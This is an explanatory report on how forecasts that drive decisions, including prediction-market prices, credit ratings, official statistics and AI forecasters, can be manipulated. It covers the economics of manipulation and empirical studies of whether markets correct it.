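# Manipulation of forecasts that drive decisions: prediction markets, credit ratings, official statistics and AI advisers

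## What does it mean to manipulate a forecast?

Forecast manipulation means changing a forecast, or the measurement behind it, for a reason other than accuracy. It can arise wherever people act on estimates. Central banks set interest rates based on their outlook for inflation, and many pension funds are allowed to buy only bonds above a certain credit rating. Anyone who gains or loses from such a decision has a reason to prefer a particular forecast or rating, whether or not it is accurate.

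Suppose a ministry must decide whether to build a flood barrier on a river. It will build if the forecast chance of a severe flood over the next ten years exceeds 30%. A flood counts as severe if the gauge at the town bridge reads above six metres. The honest forecast is 27%. A contractor expects to earn €40 million if the barrier is built. If it isn't, the funding goes to a rival project, a railway line with its own contractors and supporters in parliament.

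In this report, a forecaster is any person, market, agency or program whose estimate others act on. The contractor and the railway's backers each have a stake, meaning something to gain or lose from the decision itself. The forecast's influence is how much the decision changes when the forecast does. In this example, a rise from 10% to 15% changes nothing, but a rise from 27% to 31% moves the whole contract because it crosses the cutoff, the value at which the decision flips.

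### Five points of attack

The contractor needs four percentage points and can look for them in five places.

1. The information the forecaster reads. The contractor could pay for a study of alarming rainfall trends, or plant doctored river readings where hydrologists look for data.
2. The step that combines separate estimates. If the ministry averages ten experts and nine of them answer 27%, a tenth who answers 67% lifts the average to 31%. In a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, the price does the combining and a large purchase can lift it.
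3. The forecaster itself. Perhaps the hydrology consultancy gets most of its income from the contractor, and its analysts know it.
4. The event. Someone who leaves a sluice shut during an ordinary storm can cause a real flood, which wins any bet on flooding and also enters the record behind the next forecast.
5. The measurement. A false reading at the bridge gauge does the same work with no water at all. Where people bet on the outcome, the gauge is the settlement source: the measurement, report or price that determines which side of the contract gets the money.

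The railway's backers can use every one of these in the other direction.

Attacks on the event or the gauge can leave the forecast accurate. A forecaster who learns that someone plans to tamper with the gauge ought to raise the stated chance of a six-metre reading, and will score better for doing so. A forecast's accuracy against the official result therefore does not prove that nobody tampered with the event or the gauge.

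Both kinds of attack are no longer just hypothetical. In April 2026 the French weather service, Météo-France, filed a complaint over suspected tampering with the equipment that measures daily temperatures at Charles de Gaulle airport. Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*, report that users of the prediction market Polymarket had twice that month won bets on unexpected temperature spikes. The settlement source can also be a price, and *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) describes traders who hold a contract on an asset's price and then trade the asset itself just before settlement. As for events, the person a bet is about can sometimes decide its outcome. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission warned market operators in September 2026 about bets on whether a person will say certain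 words or attend an event, according to Law360's *CFTC Warns Prediction Platforms Of 'Mention Market' Risks*.

*Manipulation, Informed Trading, and Regulation in Leveraged Event-Linked Markets* (Nechepurenko, 2026) makes similar distinctions for markets alone, with separate definitions for manipulation of the price, of the outcome and of the process that decides the payout. These distinctions matter in practice because a better price index makes it more expensive to distort the price briefly but does nothing to discourage bribing someone who can change the event. The paper has no separate category for the dependent forecaster, which is reasonable for an exchange with thousands of traders but would be a serious omission for a rating agency with a few large clients.

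### How a forecast reaches the person who decides

The ministry could get its 27% from several kinds of forecaster, and the route matters, because each route exposes different points to attack.

A prediction market offers a contract that pays, say, €1 if the flood happens. If the contract trades at 27 cents, readers take the price as a 27% probability. Officials can see that figure without visiting the exchange. Gil (2026) reports in *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co* that, under a deal announced in August 2026, The Weather Company will show live probabilities from the prediction market Kalshi in its Weather Channel app, and Kalshi will use the company's data to settle some of its weather contracts. App users will see a percentage, but they may not see how much money traders have bet. In a thin market, one with very little trading, a single small order can shift the percentage.

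Credit ratings often affect decisions through fixed rules. An agency's analysts study a borrower's accounts, and a committee assigns a letter grade. Investment mandates and regulations then use the grade to determine, for example, whether a fund may hold the borrower's bond or how much capital a bank must set aside against it. Nobody applying these rules has to read the analysts' reasoning. Official statistics often work in the same way. A statistical office publishes a figure based on surveys and administrative records, and a law or contract uses it to set a pension increase or determine whether a government has breached a deficit limit.

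An AI forecaster is a system, built on a language model, that researches a question and returns a probability. When an official types in the question about the river, the system searches for documents and reads them, a step known as retrieval. It then weighs what it found and gives a probability, usually with some paragraphs of explanation. The official may read the explanation or only the probability. Another program may act on the probability with no official involved.

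A credit rating is a forecast because its letter grade expresses a view of how likely a borrower is to repay. A figure for last year's deficit can be treated like a forecast too, even though the deficit lies in the past. When ministers act on the figure, it is still an estimate from incomplete accounts, and the statistical office may revise it for years. In prediction markets, credit ratings, official statistics and AI advice alike, one party produces an estimate, a second acts on it, and a third has a stake in the action. The four are also linked, because official figures go into ratings and AI forecasts and settle many market contracts.

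### Scoring a probability

If a forecaster gives a river a 27% chance of flooding, neither a flood nor its absence can prove the forecast wrong. Such forecasts have to be scored over many cases, and the standard score comes from meteorology. Brier (1950) proposed it in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* to stop weather forecasters from "playing the system", that is, writing down whatever would score well instead of what they believed.

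In its usual modern form the Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. A forecast of 30% scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 if the flood comes and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 if it stays away. A forecaster who believes in the 30% therefore expects a score of

0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21.

If the same forecaster states 20% or 40% instead, the expected score rises to 0.22 either way, so honest reporting gives the lower, better score. Brier's own example has ten forecasts of the chance of rain, and it rained on three of those occasions. His scale ran from 0 to 2 because it counted rain and no rain separately, so his scores are halved here to match. A forecaster who said 30% every time would have scored 0.21. The real forecasters, who could tell wet days from dry ones to some degree, scored about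 0.095.

A proper scoring rule is a reward that makes stating what they actually believe a forecaster's best strategy, but this is guaranteed only if the forecast does not affect the outcome.

The score gives very little protection against a small exaggeration. If the true chance is 27%, a forecaster who states 31% can expect to lose only 0.04², or 0.0016 points, and the higher forecast wins the contractor €40 million. An auditor who suspected the consultancy of adding four percentage points to every forecast of this kind would need about 500 independent cases to check, and the ministry has only one river. It takes that many for the gap between stated and actual frequencies to reach two standard errors, the usual rough threshold for ruling out luck.

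### Error, inside information and capture

The outcome will rarely show whether anyone manipulated a particular forecast. Suppose a hydrologist accidentally leaves a snowmelt station out of the model and the forecast rises from 27% to 31%. The ministry builds the same barrier and the contractor earns the same money as if the omission had been intentional, but there has been no manipulation, because manipulation is a deliberate act with an aim other than accuracy. Motives are harder to detect than changes in numbers, but the definition has to include motive because otherwise every bad forecast would count as manipulation.

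Trading on inside information differs from manipulating a forecast because it can improve the forecast. A technician who knows that an upstream dam has a cracked gate might buy contracts that pay if the town floods. The purchases make the forecast better by pushing the price up towards the figure that a fully informed forecaster would give, although they may breach the technician's duty to an employer and may drive away other traders who are tired of losing to insiders. If the technician then leaves the crack unrepaired in order to win the bet, that is manipulation of the event, but the trading records might look identical in the two cases. Nechepurenko argues that, in surveillance generally, a run of profitable trades before an event is consistent with skilled research, lawful private knowledge, a breach of duty or a fixed outcome, and that only evidence about who the trader is and where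 the information came from can distinguish these explanations.

Capture is hard to classify as either error or manipulation. It is bias that arises because the forecaster depends on a party with a stake in the forecast. The consultancy's analysts choose the wetter of two defensible rainfall records. No one told them to, and each may sincerely think the choice was sound. If the contractor hired the consultancy to get that result, the hiring was manipulation, and it worked through the analysts' bias. If not, the forecast is still biased, but looking for a guilty party will not reveal the bias.

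### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

People have long suspected that numbers become unreliable once decisions depend on them, and writers usually cite two "laws" from the 1970s for this idea. The original texts are about rather different things, though writers often treat the laws as interchangeable.

Charles Goodhart was an economist at the Bank of England when he first presented *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984) at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in July 1975. Central Banking's *Lifetime achievement Charles Goodhart* quotes him as writing that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." He had in mind his own finding, published by the Bank in 1970, that the amount of money people and firms hold bore a stable relation to incomes and interest rates. The Bank used this finding as one argument for lifting its direct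 controls on lending in 1971, because if the relation held, interest rates alone could control the amount of money.

The equation broke down within a couple of years. Goodhart (1997), in *Whither Now?*, recalls that in 1972 and 1973 broad money, the measure that includes interest-bearing deposits, grew far faster than the equation predicted, even as interest rates climbed to 13%. He attributes this to the freed banks competing so hard for deposits that some customers could arguably borrow money and redeposit it at a profit. Narrow money, which the Bank had not chosen as its main gauge, remained predictable. Much the same happened in other countries, where the relation that failed worst was almost always the one for the central bank's preferred measure.

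Goodhart's law covers more than manipulation. In this case, banks pursued business under new rules and an equation that described the old rules stopped working, though nobody falsified anything. The law also has less evidence behind it than its fame suggests. In the encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart calls it a "throwaway line" that rested on "some limited empirical observation". The more familiar version, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997.

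In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), the American psychologist Donald Campbell discussed how to tell whether social programmes work. His formulation is much closer to the flood barrier example. He wrote that the more people use a quantitative social indicator for decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". He counted these as two laws, one about the indicator and one about the activity it measures, and said they held "at least" for the United States.

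One of Campbell's examples shows how using a statistic to judge performance can corrupt both the statistic and the work it measures. Some police departments were judging themselves by clearance rates, the share of crimes solved. Officers could raise the rate by not recording complaints until they had solved them, which made the figure misleading. They could also offer a burglar a lighter sentence for confessing to other unsolved burglaries, some of which the burglar had probably not committed, and this undermined justice. Campbell also compared Chicago's vote counts with its census figures. Elaborate precautions protected the vote count and hardly any protected the census, yet people trusted the census and suspected the votes. Campbell thought they were right, because votes had always decided jobs, money and power, while nobody had used the local census figures for political decisions until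 recently. He admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal.

"The more ... the more" gives the direction of the relationship but not its size. If the contractor's profit doubled, attempts to bend the forecast might double, hardly change, or appear only once the forecast came within reach of 30%, and neither author says which. A later mathematical paper, *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), addresses a related problem. It shows that the harm from pushing hard on an imperfect measure depends on how the measure's errors are distributed. If the errors are normally distributed, Goodhart's law is very weak. If huge errors are common enough, then among the cases with the very highest scores, those that score higher tend to be worse. This result describes the effects of pressure but leaves open how much pressure a given amount of influence will attract.

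Neither law includes anything that would stop the process, although a case in Campbell's paper seems to call for it. He lists the US cost-of-living index among the indicators that already had a recognised place in government decisions. A few pages later he names it, along with the census, as a figure that seemed "relatively immune to distortion". By his own law, the index should have been prone to distortion. Campbell does not explain why it was not, but he recommends studying the institutions that produced it.

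## Why would pressure grow with influence, and what could limit it?

Campbell's law gives a direction but no quantities. Some of the missing quantities come from working out what a manipulator stands to gain and lose. Bending a forecast pays when

stake × change in the chance of the decision > cost of moving the forecast + chance of being caught × penalty.

Influence affects the left-hand side. In the flood example, the forecast alone determines the decision, so a rise from 27% to 31% is worth the full €40 million to the contractor. If officials instead weighed the forecast alongside cost and local opinion, and the same rise increased the chance of building from 40% to 50%, it would be worth €4 million. If officials ignored the forecast, the rise would be worth nothing, and no sensible contractor would pay for it.

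Penalties have to be very large to offset gains of this size. If auditors catch one manipulator in twenty, only a penalty above €800 million would deter someone from taking a sure €40 million, and few contractors could pay that.

With a cutoff at 30%, adding four points to a forecast changes the decision only where the honest figure is between 26% and 30%. Across a hundred rivers, builders are therefore likely to concentrate their pressure on the few just below 30%, and opponents of flood barriers on the few just above it. If the decision changed gradually instead, for example with a slightly higher barrier for each extra point of risk, every river would attract some pressure, but none would attract as much as the rivers near a cutoff.

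The contractor also needs only one of the five points of attack. Suppose that, counting the risk of being caught, it costs €5,000 to push up a market price, €20,000 to corrupt the gauge and €60,000 to commission a slanted rainfall study. If a ministry makes the market ten times as expensive to move, the contractor will corrupt the gauge instead, so the cost of manipulation rises only from €5,000 to €20,000.

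### What it costs to move a market price

The cost of moving a forecast is usually a guess, but in one kind of prediction market anyone can calculate it. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, described an automated trader that always stands ready to buy or sell, so a market can work even when few people turn up. Its price rises as people buy and falls as they sell. Someone who moves the price from an old value to a new one ends up with

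b × ln(new ÷ old) if the event happens, and

b × ln((1 − new) ÷ (1 − old)) if it does not.

The market's sponsor chooses the liquidity parameter b. A larger b means it takes more money to move the price, but it also increases the sponsor's maximum loss, which is 0.69b from a starting price of 0.5, however many people trade. The formula applies a proper scoring rule to each trader in turn, so a trader with no outside stake expects to earn the most by reporting their true belief.

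Suppose b is $10,000 and the price and true probability are both 0.5. A manipulator who wants to raise the price to 0.7 must buy 8,473 contracts, each paying $1 if the event happens, for $5,108. The manipulator makes a profit of $3,365 if the event happens and loses $5,108 if it doesn't, for an average loss of $872, or about 0.087b.

Suppose the manipulator has a $1 million stake in a decision, and the higher price makes the favourable decision ten percentage points more likely. The push is then worth $100,000 to the manipulator, about 115 times its cost. To make it unprofitable, the sponsor would have to raise b to about $1.15 million and accept a possible loss of nearly $800,000.

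Small pushes are cheaper still. If b is €10,000, moving the flood price from an honest 27% to 31% costs €38 on average. Moving it from an honest 10% to 31% costs €1,260, which is 33 times as much for about five times the distance. This gives manipulators a second reason to target forecasts near cutoffs, besides the greater chance of changing the decision.

The cost of a small push is roughly b × push² ÷ 2p(1 − p), where p is the true probability. If the decision responds smoothly to the price, the gain rises only in proportion to the push, and the most profitable push is

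stake × influence × p(1 − p) ÷ b,

where influence is the change in the chance of the decision for each unit change in the price. Doubling the influence doubles the best push and quadruples the profit from it. With no penalty there is no safe level of influence, because a tiny push costs almost nothing and even a small stake will justify one. A fixed expected penalty changes this. Nobody manipulates until the profit exceeds the penalty, and then sizeable pushes appear all at once.

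These figures assume that nobody trades against the manipulator. Traders who know the true probability is 0.5 would sell at 0.7 and gain, on average, the $872 that the manipulator loses. The manipulator could push the price up again for another $872 each time, and the $100,000 would pay for 114 rounds. Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy*, argue that such profits can attract enough informed traders to make prices more accurate. But *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) points out that much of the evidence for accurate prices comes from markets that capped each trader's position at a few thousand dollars, and that traders with enough money may hold a price away from its proper level for some time.

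### How influence can create a stake

The contractor had an interest in the decision before any forecast existed. Goldstein and Guembel (2008), in *Manipulation and the Allocational Role of Prices*, show that a price that influences a decision can give someone an interest in it even if they had none before. In their model of the stock market, a company is considering an investment that looks worthwhile on average but may turn out badly. Its manager watches the share price in case outside traders know something. One speculator sometimes has good information and sometimes none, and nobody else can tell which.

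If the manager already knows whether the investment is good, the share price does not affect the decision to invest. A speculator without information then never makes the opening trade, because selling would push the price down and the speculator would receive less for the shares than they were worth.

If the manager is learning from the price, the speculator can profit without knowing anything. The speculator bets on a fall by selling borrowed shares, which is known as short selling, and then sells more. The manager takes the falling price as bad news and cancels the investment. Since the investment was worth making on average, cancelling it lowers the company's value, and the speculator can buy back the shares for less than the first sale brought in. Buying shares to provoke a bad investment would not work, because the speculator would own part of the company that made it.

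The scheme requires that selling be enough to make the manager cancel. That is more likely when the investment was only slightly attractive to begin with, which puts the company close to a cutoff at an expected profit of zero. It is also more likely when the outcome is very uncertain, or when the manager has reason to think traders are well informed. When the price's effect on the investment is very strong, every equilibrium of the model includes manipulation. (An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which nobody gains by changing their own alone.)

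### How far to rely on a report that people can bend

A decision-maker who expects manipulation can rely on the forecast less. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, worked out how much less in a deliberately simple model. A user wants to match a decision to some truth T, such as the quality of a website that a search engine has to rank. The user sees only a report, and gives it a weight w. The more weight the report gets, the more the person behind it distorts it:

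report = T + w × M.

M is the hidden motive, which covers both how much that person cares about the decision and how easily they can distort the report. Let T and M be unrelated, each with an average of zero and a variance of 1. The user's decision is w × report, so it misses the truth by w²M − (1 − w)T, and the expected squared error is

(1 − w)² + w⁴.

The first term is the loss from leaving out part of the truth. The second is the damage done by the motive to distort the report. It grows quickly with w because a higher weight makes people distort the report more and also carries more of that distortion into the decision.

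| Weight on the report | How the user arrives at it | Weight the resulting reports would justify | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ignores the report | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.59 | Commits in advance to the best weight | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| 0.68 | Keeps adjusting until no change seems worthwhile | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 1 | Trusts the report fully | 0.50 | 1.00 |

In this example, trusting the report completely is as bad as never reading it. A user who starts with full trust will find that half the variation in the reports comes from people's motive to distort them, and will cut the weight given to the reports from 1 to 0.5. People then distort less, so the reports improve and the user raises the weight to 0.8. The weight then moves to 0.61, then 0.73, and eventually settles at about 0.68, where it matches what the data support. This is the equilibrium for a user who cannot commit to a different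 weight.

Stopping at a weight of 0.59 is better than going to 0.68. The lower weight makes the reports more honest, enough to justify a weight of 0.74, so the user is deliberately ignoring some of the information in them. At 0.68, even the best use of the reports leaves an error of 0.32. At 0.59, the best use would leave 0.26, and underweighting the reports adds only 0.03, for a total of 0.29. The same logic holds for other values in the model, because near the equilibrium a small cut in the weight loses almost no information but starts to improve the reports immediately.

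The user does have to commit to the lower weight. Once the reports are in, the user will be tempted to raise it to 0.74, and people who expect that will distort their reports more. Competition makes committing harder. As Frankel and Kartik note, a bank that made less than full use of credit scores would be at a disadvantage to its rivals. Its restraint would also do little to change borrowers' behaviour while every other bank still used the scores. In *Muddled Information*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) found that letting more people see a signal can make it less informative for those who already relied on it. A credit rating can therefore become less useful to its first users as others adopt it.

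Giving a report less weight reduces the damage from a larger stake but cannot remove it. If the stake doubles, so that the same weight produces twice the distortion, the best weight falls to 0.42 and the error rises to 0.46. With ten times the stake, the best weight is 0.16 and the error is 0.77, which is not much better than having no report at all. When a decision draws on several kinds of data, it is best to cut the weight most on whatever is easiest to manipulate. Frankel and Kartik give the example of a credit score. If the length of someone's credit history is harder to manipulate than how much of their credit they are using now, the score should rely more on the first and less on the second.

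The model assumes a smooth response, so it does not directly cover a cutoff like the ministry's 30%. It also treats distortion as pure waste. If a college wants applicants to study harder, giving a test more weight may be right even though the scores then become a worse measure of who was well prepared to begin with. The most important assumption is that motives vary and the user cannot see them. If everyone exaggerated by the same known amount, the user could subtract it and rely on the report completely.

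### Known and hidden interests

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2011), in *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives*, reached a similar conclusion about prediction markets. In their example, a health agency orders flu vaccine according to a market forecast of how widespread flu will be. A vaccine maker trades first and earns more if the final price is high. A second trader, who has separate information and no outside interest, trades last. The market uses Hanson's rule, and everyone knows the vaccine maker has a stake.

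One of their numerical examples shows how the forecast can remain useful despite the incentive to manipulate it. With b scaled up to $10,000, the vaccine maker earns $100 for each percentage point on the final price. Its private information implies either a 64% chance of widespread flu, which is good news for sales, or a 54% chance, which is bad news.

1. Suppose the second trader believes whatever the vaccine maker's trade implies. With bad news, the company could still push the price to 64%. It would lose $210 in the market on average, but the misled second trader would leave the final price ten points higher, which is worth $1,000. So the company would lie.
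2. The second trader can work this out and stops believing a price of 64%. That hurts the company when the news really is good.
3. There is a limit to how far the company would go with bad news. Pushing the price to 74.7% would cost it $1,000, the whole of the gain.
4. With good news, the company can therefore prove it by pushing the price to 74.7%. This costs only $280, because its contracts are more likely to pay out.
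5. The second trader sees 74.7% and infers good news, or sees 54% and infers bad news. Either way, that trader adds the separate information and moves the price to where all the evidence puts it.

The final price is accurate even though the vaccine maker exaggerated earlier. Chen and colleagues compare this to Michael Spence's theory of education, in which able workers get qualifications that less able workers would find too hard to be worth getting.

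This result may not hold when stakes are large. If the vaccine maker earned $10,000 per point instead of $100, it would have to push the price to within about one ten-billionth of certainty to be believed, and no real exchange quotes prices that finely. Chen and colleagues show that under scoring rules that cap a trader's losses, a large enough stake leaves the company with no convincing trade. Even the $100 example has other equilibria, in which the company sometimes or always makes the same trade whatever its news and the second trader learns less. Chen and colleagues give reasons to think the informative equilibrium is more natural, but acknowledge that it is hard to say which one real traders would reach.

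Uncertainty about whether the first trader has a stake does more damage. A trader with good news and no stake has no reason to exaggerate and moves the price to 64%. A vaccine maker with bad news can make the same trade, and the second trader cannot tell them apart, so some information is lost. In the example, this happens once the possible stake exceeds about $21 per percentage point. Any nonzero chance of such a stake is enough, although the loss should be small if traders with one are rare. A contractor trading under its own name may therefore do less harm than an anonymous account that might belong to the contractor.

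### What holds the pressure down

Distrust is one limit on manipulation, because a manipulator depends on the forecast being useful most of the time. In Goldstein and Guembel's model, share prices never do more harm than good overall, because if they did, managers would ignore them and manipulation would no longer be profitable. But people can also distrust a forecast too much. *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets* reports an experiment in which suspicion led managers to choose worse policies even when nobody was manipulating the market.

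Influence can also raise the costs on the right-hand side of the inequality, as it did for Chicago's vote counts. An influential forecast may attract auditors and journalists, and an influential market may attract more traders, which makes its price harder to move. The most profitable push stays the same size if b in its formula grows as fast as influence. But this may not happen, and officials may start relying on a number long before anyone thinks to protect it.

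Rivals can push the forecast the other way, as the railway's backers would. If both sides push equally hard, the forecast ends up where it started and each side has wasted its money. But the sides are often unequal. The contractor has €40 million at stake, whereas each taxpayer who would help fund the barrier might have only a few euros at stake.

Rival manipulators don't necessarily restore the lost information. In Frankel and Kartik's model, the harm comes from how much motives vary, even if they average out to zero. Adding a second group whose hidden motive varies as much as the first group's and is unrelated to it lowers the best weight on the report from 0.59 to 0.50 and raises the error from 0.29 to 0.38. Rivals improve the report only if their distortions tend to offset each other case by case.

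### Four predictions

If this account is right, four patterns should show up in real forecasts.

1. Manipulation clusters at cutoffs. There should be too many forecasts just on the favourable side and too few just short of it, while forecasts far from any cutoff look normal. The late trades described in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* fit this pattern, since they were heaviest when the bet was close to even.
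2. Manipulation is more common in thin conditions, such as a market with few traders or a forecast that rests on a single source. If it were just as common in busy markets as in quiet ones, the cost of moving the price could not be what was holding people back.
3. Manipulation happens at the cheapest point of attack, and moves when someone protects that point. A fall in fake market orders would mean little if tampering with gauges rose at the same time.
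4. Manipulation increases after reliance increases. The cleanest test is a rule that suddenly makes a number matter more without changing who produces it or how well it is protected. Bias should appear after the rule takes effect, be largest among those with the most to gain, and shrink if the rule goes. Simply comparing influential forecasts with obscure ones is a weaker test, because the influential ones may also be better guarded.

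## Do traders correct a manipulated market price?

The costs in the last section are for a market where nobody trades against the manipulator. Economists who favour prediction markets expect other traders to do so and push the price back. In most experiments the price does move back, but often only part of the way. How far it moves depends on how many people are trading, how much money they have and whether they have their own idea of the right price.

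### The case for self-correction

Hanson and Oprea (2009) argue that manipulators can make a market price more accurate by giving other traders a reason to pay for research. When prices are already about right, a trader who commissions a $600 study can't earn the money back. If a manipulator is likely to lose $872 to better-informed traders, as in the earlier example, the study can pay for itself. The manipulator's losses then fund research that can also correct other errors in the price.

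In Hanson and Oprea's model, other traders don't know exactly what price the manipulator wants, but they know what to expect on average and adjust for it. If they expect the manipulator to want a high price, the price ends up no higher on average. They can't adjust for the unpredictable part of the manipulator's aim, which acts like random noise in the price. This noise raises the profits of informed traders, so more people become informed, and prices can become more accurate on average. In Frankel and Kartik's model of a single report, unpredictable motives made the report less informative because nobody earned anything by finding out the truth.

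The argument depends on three conditions. Traders need enough money to absorb the manipulator's orders. They need to know roughly what the right price is, or be able to find out. They also need to expect manipulation, because a trader who thinks news caused a sudden price rise will buy instead of selling.

### Experiments in which prices recovered

Hanson, Oprea and Porter tested whether traders correct manipulated prices in a laboratory experiment, *Information Aggregation and Manipulation in an Experimental Market* (2006). Their subjects traded an asset of uncertain value, and some earned a bonus that depended on the median price. Prices were no less accurate with these manipulators present, because the other traders changed the prices at which they were willing to trade. But *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets* points out that prices in this experiment did not fully combine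 the traders' information even without manipulators, so there was less accuracy to lose. In *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (2013), Deck, Lin and Porter found that prices carried no information when manipulators were present, and that inexperienced observers who made forecasts after watching the trading tended to predict the opposite of the correct answer.

In *Can Asset Markets Be Manipulated?* (1998), the behavioural economist Colin Camerer placed bets of $500 and $1,000 on randomly chosen racehorses and cancelled them before the race. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) reports that he cancelled the bets around 12 minutes after placing them and that their effect on the odds vanished within about 20 minutes. Levy (2026), in *Midterm elections shaping up as big business for gamblers*, quotes a law professor who finds the same study more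 worrying, because a large bet led other people to back the same horse. In the professor's account, too, the effect faded as the race approached.

A racetrack is a favourable place for correction because regular bettors have seen many similar races and probably agree on roughly what the odds should be. Camerer also withdrew his bets, so the experiment shows whether other people's reactions persisted afterwards, not whether they could offset a bet that stayed in place.

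In the early twentieth century, politicians sometimes bet on themselves to look stronger. Rhode and Strumpf studied such episodes in *Manipulating Political Stock Markets* (2006) and found that prices moved at first but soon returned close to their earlier levels. They also placed 15 bets on the 2000 presidential election in two linked markets on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small academic exchange. The effects of these bets were also short-lived.

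These studies persuaded many economists that manipulation hardly matters. But Rasooly and Rozzi point out that nobody knows where the price in a historical episode would have gone without the manipulator. Experiments can address this by comparing manipulated markets with untouched ones, but 15 bets in two linked markets are too few to detect a modest lasting effect.

### A test on 817 markets

Rasooly and Rozzi ran a much larger experiment on Manifold, a site where anyone can create a market. About 10,000 people were active on it at the time. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they chose 817 markets on subjects such as elections, wars and artificial intelligence. They randomly assigned each market to a purchase that raised the price by five percentage points, a purchase that lowered it by five, or no trade. They then recorded prices every hour for 30 days, and once more after 60 days.

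The two kinds of purchase created a ten-point gap between the average prices of the two groups. If other traders had fully corrected the pushes, the gap would have closed. It fell to 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60, so traders had undone only 44% of the push after two months. Most of the first month's correction came in the first week.

The paper's model helps to explain why correction stops early. Suppose traders' estimates of an event's probability range from 0% to 100%, and someone pushes the price from 50% to 55%. Traders who think the chance is 20% will bet a little more against the event, and those who think it is 80% will buy a little less. Both reactions lower the price. But each trader has limited money and dislikes risk, so they stop before the price returns to 50%. In a simulation with 11 traders, they undid about 40% of the push. With more traders,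 the price recovered further and faster. If traders treated the market price as the best available evidence, the price did not recover at all.

The real markets differed in much the same way.

| Feature of the market | Share of the push undone after a week, with the feature | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Some trading in the previous 24 hours | 51% | 19% |
| Same question on Metaculus, a separate forecasting site | 47% | 23% |
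| Number of traders at or above the median | 33% | 17% |
| Total trading at or above the median | 31% | 19% |

Only the difference for recent trading is statistically significant at the 5% level, and busy markets may differ from quiet ones in other ways. Still, the pattern fits the prediction that manipulation is easier in thin markets. The Metaculus result also suggests that an independent estimate helps traders correct a manipulated price, because traders who can look up a second opinion rely less on the market price.

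For the contractor in the flood example, incomplete correction makes the scheme more expensive but does not rule it out. If traders undo 44% of any push within two months, the contractor has to push the price up by about seven points to keep a gain of four at the end of that time. The contractor could also buy again whenever the price slipped, which Rasooly and Rozzi did not try.

Manifold's forecasts are nevertheless quite accurate. Events priced at about 40% have happened about 40% of the time, and by one comparison the site did better than several traditional prediction markets in the 2022 US midterms. But a lasting error of 2.8 points, the average left in each market after 60 days, adds only about 0.0008 to the expected Brier score, so a good overall record doesn't show that individual prices are hard to manipulate.

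Manifold ran on play money. Users could convert winnings into charitable donations but not cash, so they had less reason to look for mispriced contracts. Rasooly and Rozzi tested whether this mattered when Manifold briefly offered markets in a currency that users could exchange for dollars. They pushed prices by four points in 110 of these markets, at an average cost of $15.72. On each of the six days for which they had full data, prices were still higher in the markets they had pushed up than in those they had pushed down. Among markets with recent trading, correction was about as strong with dollars (43%) as with play money (51%).

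The more serious limitation is that the markets were small. In the main experiment, Rasooly and Rozzi excluded every market that would have cost more than 200 units of play money, bought for $2, to move by five points. The typical market had attracted about 27 traders. The dollar markets were also tiny. Neither experiment shows what would happen in a presidential election market with hundreds of millions of dollars at stake. More traders would be watching for errors there, but manipulation would also cost more to undo and might look more like trading by someone with real information.

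### Very large bets on Romney and Trump

The best evidence from a large market comes from Intrade, an Irish exchange that took more than $230 million in bets on the 2012 US presidential election. *Wishful Thinking, Manipulation, and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Rothschild and Sethi, 2015) uses a record of every transaction, with account numbers in place of names. One account bet steadily on Mitt Romney and against Barack Obama, and lost almost $6.9 million. In the last two weeks before the election, it supplied a third of all the money bet on Romney.

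Transaction records show that on the afternoon of election day, the big Romney account was offering on Intrade to sell more than 35,000 Obama contracts at 70% to 71% and to buy more than 40,000 Romney contracts at 28% to 30%. Obama's price there could not rise above that level until other traders had bought everything on offer. His price climbed on Betfair, a British exchange, as results came in, but stayed near 70% on Intrade for hours. The account spent more than $375,000 to hold the price during one 90-minute period that evening. It withdrew at about 9 p.m. Eastern time, almost exactly when Colorado became the last swing state to close its polls. Obama's price on Intrade then shot up to Betfair's level.

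Many people could see that prices on the two exchanges differed, but traders did not have the money they needed on Intrade to close the gap. At 7:30 p.m., buying through the wall of orders would have taken over $100,000, and traders could not transfer funds to Intrade at short notice. Betting on both exchanges at once also required separate deposits and dealing in two currencies.

The mix of traders on Intrade may have made correction harder too. Hanson and Oprea's argument relies on people who will take whichever side is underpriced, but 87% of Intrade's traders never switched candidates. Traders who would back either candidate, depending on the price, made up only 15% of the volume. Another 16% came from people who profited when the contract prices didn't add up to 100%. With Obama at 70% and Romney at 30%, the prices did add up to 100%, so those traders had nothing to correct.

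None of this proves the trader's motive. The trader may simply have believed Romney would win, although Romney contracts were consistently cheaper on Betfair. The trader may also have been insuring against losses on shares, but share prices barely responded to the candidates' chances that year and, if anything, rose when Obama did well. Rothschild and Sethi think the most likely aim was to keep up donations, morale and turnout. They doubt that it worked, because people discussed the odd prices online at the time and could compare them with prices on other exchanges.

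*Manipulation in Prediction Markets* reports that in 2024 Polymarket traced $45 million in bets on Donald Trump to a single French trader, and that the bets temporarily raised Trump's odds. The trader told The Wall Street Journal that the aim was to make money and that private polls supported the bet. Trump won and the bets paid off, but one result can't show what the right probability was beforehand.

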